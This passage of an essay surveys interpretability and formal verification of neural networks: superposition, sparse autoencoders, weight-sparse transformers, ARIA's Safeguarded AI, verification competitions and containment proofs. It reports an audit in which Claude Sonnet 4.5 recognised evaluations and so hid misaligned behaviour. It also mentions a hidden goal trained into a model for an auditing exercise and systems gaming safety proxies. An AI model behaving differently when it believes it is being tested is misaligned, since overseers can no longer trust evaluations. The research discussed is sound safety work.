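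Adler and Shavit also built networks that nearly reach the bound, with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. For ANDs whose inputs feed few other gates, the construction assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to that set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of the two inputs, so it stays on only if both are active. Overlap between the sets causes stray activity, which later averaging and thresholding remove completely. The basic version assumes at most two active inputs, and the required network size grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

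So n neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but for tasks like these they can compute at most on the order of n²/log n. A network that computes close to this many features has an exact symbolic description, but one that is hardly shorter than its weights. Adler and Shavit's network, for example, computes an arbitrary list of m′ ANDs. The list takes about m′ log m′ bits to write down, and the network's weights take only a logarithmic factor more.

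It is less clear that training produces such constructions. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found their scheme of shared neuron sets in small trained networks. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task, although it restricted only the number of neurons, not the number of weights.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on how reliability is measured. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a vector storing m features needs before a layer of threshold units can read every pairwise AND from it. If k features are active, k is much smaller than m, and the units use a simple fixed threshold, about 8k·ln m dimensions make it very likely that every output is right. Bringing the average number of errors down to zero takes about 16k·ln m. The figures differ because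 all the units share the same readings, so a rare input can produce many errors at once.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If a network is a compressed version of a larger one, it may be possible to undo the compression. Sparse autoencoders try to do this by rebuilding each activation vector from a few directions, called features, in a long list. They are trained to reconstruct the vector accurately, with a penalty or limit on the number of active features.

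A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, and the error can greatly reduce the model's performance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on GPT-4 that replaced the activations at one layer with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's loss rose to what it had been after 10% of its training compute. A list of features with plausible labels can therefore omit much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one.

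Researchers also disagree about whether the features are basic units of the network. When the list of features gets longer, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a critique that reports finding only 9 of 180 board features in a network trained on the game Othello. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which weakens the case for replacing neurons with those features.

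Similar doubts apply to cross-layer transcoders, the substitute networks used to make the attribution graphs for 36 + 59. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a Boolean toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. This is a reason to rely more on the interventions in the real model than on the graphs for Haiku, though it does not show that those graphs are wrong.

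### Splitting up the weights

Several groups now decompose the weights themselves. In the example with three features, the weights form a 2 × 3 table with one column per feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits tables like this into one matrix per feature, each with a single nonzero column. If only x₁ is active, deleting the other two matrices hardly changes the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this idea to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They wrote each of its 24 internal weight matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces, and trained the pieces so that as few as possible matter on any given input. It must be possible to remove any combination of the other pieces without much damage. This is stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once, because two pieces might cancel each other and seem unimportant only when both are removed.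 During training, an adversary therefore searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

The model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 matter at each token. The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. Its last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which that model had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
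|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

These figures cover the whole model, so they look good next to the 10% for one layer of GPT-4, though the two models are too different for a direct comparison. The results are worse against the adversary. After 20 steps of search, the divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions had little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, but a guarantee based on the 205 pieces would need some bound on the effects of the other pieces.

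The decomposition shortens the description of what the model does on any one input, but not the description of the whole model. Each rank-one piece of one of these matrices takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to describe, so 10,000 pieces take roughly 15 to 38 million. The original matrices contain about 28 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used descriptions of the model's computation on single inputs to edit by hand how it predicts emotions, which is good evidence that at least some pieces do what their labels suggest.

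*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied the approach to a larger model, Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. The paper ties each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes.

### Training with mostly zero weights

A more direct approach is to prevent the compression. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

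They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when everything outside it is fixed at its average value. At the same overall loss on code, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

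One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks. It is positive for both single and double marks.
2. Another neuron in that layer records the type. It is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string uses the detector to find the opening mark, and copies the type from there.
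4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This description is short and nearly discrete, but a circuit for nested lists is less so. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second attention head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the full model did close nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction of a new failure is strong evidence for the mechanism. When the researchers forced every node in their circuits to take just two values, the circuits still worked on some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes have three meaningful values or values that grow steadily through the text.

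Gao and colleagues' best examples are three circuits that they chose because they looked simple. Fully examining each one took about a day. They acknowledge that fixing the rest of the model at its average values is a lenient test. A test that let the supposedly irrelevant parts take any value they have on real text was much harder to pass. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but argues that the circuits do not match the model's true computations.

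Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where in the text this would matter, and tested the rule on new text. A rule held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model. In two small story-writing models with the same architecture, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

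### What compactness costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an open problem.

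Because sparse models take so much compute to train, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same features, but not yet that they use the same circuits.

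These results show that training can produce compact mechanisms for simple tasks, but the sparse networks are less efficient than dense ones. The AND circuits suggest that a sparse network holds much the same information as a compressed one, in a more readable form. A network with one neuron per AND needs m′ neurons instead of roughly √m′, but each neuron has only two nonzero input weights. Listing those weights and their positions takes about m′ log m′ bits, close to the length of the compressed network's weights. By this count, superposition saves neurons without making the description much shorter. Current chips run sparse networks inefficiently because they move and multiply weights in solid blocks and cannot skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that even purpose-built hardware would not make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones, and their training method also leaves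 many neurons permanently inactive.

Nobody has shown that this calculation holds for language models, whose features are not all yes-or-no. Even if it does, only the circuit for each task becomes compact. The whole model still has millions of nonzero weights, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect of a system that has to store many separate facts. To limit the compute needed, Gao and colleagues propose training sparse models, with bridges, on narrow but important behaviours such as deception. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training would not produce one.

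## What a proof about a frontier model would require

A compact circuit for closing quotation marks is still far from a proof about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A proof needs a precise mathematical statement and a verifier that can finish in a reasonable time. For a large model, it also needs an interpretation that reduces the verifier's computation, because there are too many inputs to check individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

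### Stating what to prove

For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, the statement to prove is that its accuracy is at least some figure. "This model does not cause harm" is much harder to state precisely, because whether a chatbot's advice harms anyone depends on who reads it and what that person does next, and neither is part of the network.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a mathematical world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a self-driving car, the world model might cover other vehicles, the road and the weather, and the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules.

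Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Defining harm directly would take a very detailed world model, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs from the network, which is again the problem of interpretation. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a system optimises for it, after which the system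 can score well on the substitute and still give harmful advice (Goodhart's law).

Human behaviour is also a problem, since an accurate model of people would itself be a very capable AI system. The proposal is to specify a set of possible behaviours and require that the system be safe under all of them. This keeps the world model simple but makes the requirement stricter. For a chatbot, a set that covers every reader would include people who misuse almost any useful answer.

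Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The second is that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last reply is the weakest because it suggests that good predictive models can exist, but not that anyone could check them, and they themselves rank a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models.

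Specifications are much easier to write for narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Their approach does not require anyone to understand the AI. If a model writes a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, whether the proof is valid does not depend on how the model produced it.

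### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple went on to direct a programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

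In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

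The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-assisted proof and on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. These goals are useful, but they mostly concern conventional programs and chips. The thesis is more cautious about neural networks, and says it may not be tractable to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable.

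### The verification problem

A separate field has worked for years on proving properties of networks directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the field's basic problem. Given a network f, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, is there an input x that meets the condition and makes f(x) unsafe? If not, the network is safe on every input that meets the condition.

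Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. A verifier can then split the problem by the sign of x. The second term is 0 when x is at least 0, and the first term is 0 when x is negative, so the output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim. The leading verifiers use better bounds and split only where they need to, but in the worst case every ReLU doubles the number of cases.

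No method is likely to avoid this for every network, because ReLU units can compute logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is a AND b, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is a OR b, and 1 − a is NOT a. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so the definition of an unsafe output can rule out the values in between by requiring this expression to be zero. A verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore decide whether any inputs make a given logical formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the formula's length.

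Real networks may be easier to verify than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 3,618 problems about 553 networks and time limits that averaged about two and a half minutes per problem. The table gives some examples.

| Task | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 |
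| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network's inclusion means only that someone proposed problems about it, and the tools may not have solved them. Even the largest network included has only about one fifty-eighth as many weights as Llama3-8B, which is itself far from a frontier model.

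The number of inputs matters as well as the number of weights. With five inputs, a verifier can divide a whole range of flight conditions into boxes and check each one. With thousands, verifiers usually check only a small region around a given input, such as whether the label stays the same for all images whose pixel values are each within some small amount of a given photograph's. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If each may change by 1/255 in either direction, the region covers at most about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. Guarantees for a million photographs would still leave out nearly every photograph taken in future.

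Unlike a local guarantee, the proofs about models that find the largest number covered every possible input, and they assumed the model was wrong on any input they could not certify. A local guarantee for a language model might cover small rewordings of known prompts, but the dangerous prompts may be ones nobody has thought of.

A guarantee about a network's outputs also may not cover their consequences. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a companion contest in which the network controls a mathematically modelled system, so the property to be proved concerns how the system behaves over time. This is closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues want, but only for systems whose dynamics people can write down.

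### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 contest, to certify circuits in image classifiers. They combined the network and a copy of it, with everything outside the circuit fixed at zero in the copy, into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then checked whether any input near the given images could make the two sets of logits differ by more than a chosen tolerance. An ordinary faithfulness test compares the circuit with the network only on sample inputs. To find the circuits, they removed one part at a time and kept each removal only if the verifier could still certify the match.

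The baseline was the same search using sampled inputs. Certified circuits always stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and the table shows how often the circuits found with sampled inputs did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average parts, sampled / certified | Average time, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
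| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

In a second experiment, the researchers let the parts outside the circuit take any values they reach on a continuous region of inputs. Circuits found by fixing those parts at zero or at an average passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time. So a circuit that passes ordinary ablation tests can fail on inputs very close to the ones tested, at least in these small vision networks.

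Certification makes circuits more trustworthy, but certified circuits do not yet shorten proofs. Each query covers both the network and the copied circuit, which is more work than analysing the network alone. A certified circuit might save work later if someone needed to prove many properties over the same region. They could prove the properties about the circuit and allow for the tolerance, although the circuit would still not be an interpretation.

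Finding the smallest circuit is a hard problem of its own. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes the XOR of six units, whose values are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0.

The result is always x₂. The first three units form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But the second and third units are both copies of x₁, and removing them together leaves the first unit, x₂, which is faithful by itself. A search that tests one removal at a time can therefore stop too early. The second and fourth units also form a faithful circuit. Neither is faithful alone, so removing units from this pair cannot produce a smaller faithful circuit, even though the first unit is one.

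If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the one-at-a-time search always ends with a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without making it unfaithful, but this circuit may not be the smallest. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one part from every "blocking set", a group of parts that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. Finding this smallest set is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete.

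Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in general, even for a single input. Given any list of groups of objects, we can build a network with one unit per object, each with the value 1, that outputs 1 if every group has at least one active unit and 0 otherwise. The smallest set of units that preserves this output when the others are set to zero is the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set of objects that includes at least one from every group, and finding that set is NP-hard.

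Solvers often handle hitting-set problems well in practice, and in some runs Hadad and colleagues could certify that a circuit was the smallest possible. A proof also needs only a circuit small enough to save work, not the smallest one, so this hardness result is less of an obstacle than the amount of computation verification requires.

### Why explaining 96% may prove nothing

The circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B has an average faithfulness of 0.96. A score like that is good evidence of where a computation happens, but it might not support any bound.

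A proof has to limit the error on each input it certifies, but the variance an interpretation explains is an average over typical inputs. Suppose an interpretation explains 96% of the variance in a model's logits. The unexplained part then has a fifth of the logits' standard deviation, because √0.04 = 0.2. If the logits' standard deviation is 5, the typical error is about 1, and a correct answer that leads by 4 seems safe. But if the best available limit on the error comes from adding up the sizes of everything the interpretation omits, it could easily be 50. The verifier then couldn't certify any inputs, even if the actual error never exceeded 2.

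Long outputs make the requirement stricter. Suppose someone did prove that each token has at most a 4% chance of being unacceptable. Without knowing how failures at different tokens overlap, we have to assume the worst case, in which no two occur in the same output and their probabilities add. The bound on the chance of failure then reaches 100% after 25 tokens. Keeping it at one in a million for a 1,000-token answer would require a bound of one in a billion per token.

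A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, made the related argument that answering a question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Examples of such structure in real language models include backup parts that take over when the main ones fail and attention heads that work against the correct answer.

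A proof can sometimes leave much of a network unexplained. The cubic proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers needed little insight, but only because the verifier could compute the small tables exactly. In a frontier model, the unexplained part would be far too large to compute this way. Even for the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number, nobody has published an account that predicts its errors.

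### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now produce long proofs that computers check, and they build verification tools. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest, was built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Such a program is useful, but its answers are not automatically trustworthy. Ladner and colleagues can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the input, but they have no equally simple way to confirm a report that a network is safe. The rules therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one.

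A formal proof avoids this difficulty because a small, trusted program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that found it. Ammann hopes to extend this to systems with neural controllers by using certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles. If each step halves x, then x² is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. For complicated systems, AI can search for such a function by training a network to represent it.

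An AI with better search could find a proof with less computation, but the length of the shortest proof depends only on the network, the statement and the rules of proof. A single input can show that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety must cover every possible input. If NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, any system of efficiently checkable proofs has safe networks whose shortest safety proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

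That result is about the worst case, and trained networks may often have short proofs that people have missed. People wrote all the compact proofs for small networks by hand, so AI could help a great deal by searching for interpretations and turning them into verifiers. It could also make much longer proofs practical. But nobody has shown that large trained models tend to have manageable proofs.

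AI might help more by changing the system to be verified. It could train networks to satisfy a verifier from the start, or replace part of a network with ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extracting code from trained networks, as Michaud and colleagues did for small recurrent ones. Extracting code seems most promising for components with a clearly defined task, but it is least helpful for general-purpose models, which people use because nobody can write the equivalent program.

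Mistakes in the specification also matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions, since the checker verifies the rest. If an AI wrote both the statement and its proof, it might validly prove a statement that is irrelevant to safety.

### Full understanding or useful tools

In his essay, Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He compares it to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed output. He argues that understanding should also help people predict when a safety method will stop working on future models. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretation, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now. He considers this a reason to improve the techniques, and hopes that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's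 2018 language model, would make later models easier to understand.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, adds that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Complete access makes experiments easier, but it does not make the explanation short. Biologists also do not usually try to prove that an organism will never behave in a certain way.

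By contrast, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests that researchers can run on current models. Earlier that year, Nanda had said in an interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for robust guarantees.

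The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important without reverse-engineering the model. But they measured the 8% on particular tests with one intervention, so it does not set an upper limit on misaligned behaviour elsewhere.

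The DeepMind team also reports that sparse autoencoders were disappointing on several proxy tasks. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. It wants some researchers to continue ambitious work, but argues that the average researcher should move towards practical problems.

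*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply from May 2026, argues that this combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with simpler methods that don't require it. The essay predicts that the work that survives over time will be whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Its example is a method that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. The method's developers acknowledge that the descriptions could include structure that the activations do not contain.

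This is a fair warning about how groups choose projects, but proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one experiment the DeepMind team cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others had to discover it. The dispute matters less for proofs, since neither side can currently offer a guarantee about a frontier model. Gao, however, is aiming for the kind of complete account that a proof could use.

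As a compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests training AI assistants to interpret other models. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour and answer questions about it. The assistant might then interpret far more of the model than any person could. Its answers would not be guarantees, but a verifier could still use its suggestions safely. In the proofs for permutation networks, for example, a wrong list of vectors could weaken the bound but never make it false.

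### Estimates and outer defences

ARC's mechanistic estimates lack the guarantee of a proof but still require a detailed account of the network. So far the method has succeeded mainly on random networks. If it worked for trained models, its estimates could be more useful than proofs for some purposes. A reliable estimate that a failure has a one-in-a-million probability would be more informative than a proof that the probability is below one in ten. But such an estimate is an average over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that are very rare in that distribution.

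Another option is to prove properties of the software around a model. Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's first target after the change of plan was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems. One aim of ARIA's new projects is to contain AI agents.

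A proof that software allows a model to send messages through only one channel holds whatever the model's weights compute, provided the hardware works as assumed and the specification covers every possible route. This kind of proof seems the most achievable for systems that include a frontier model. It can show that the model can reach only certain files, machines and networks, but it cannot show that the messages passing through the permitted channel are harmless.
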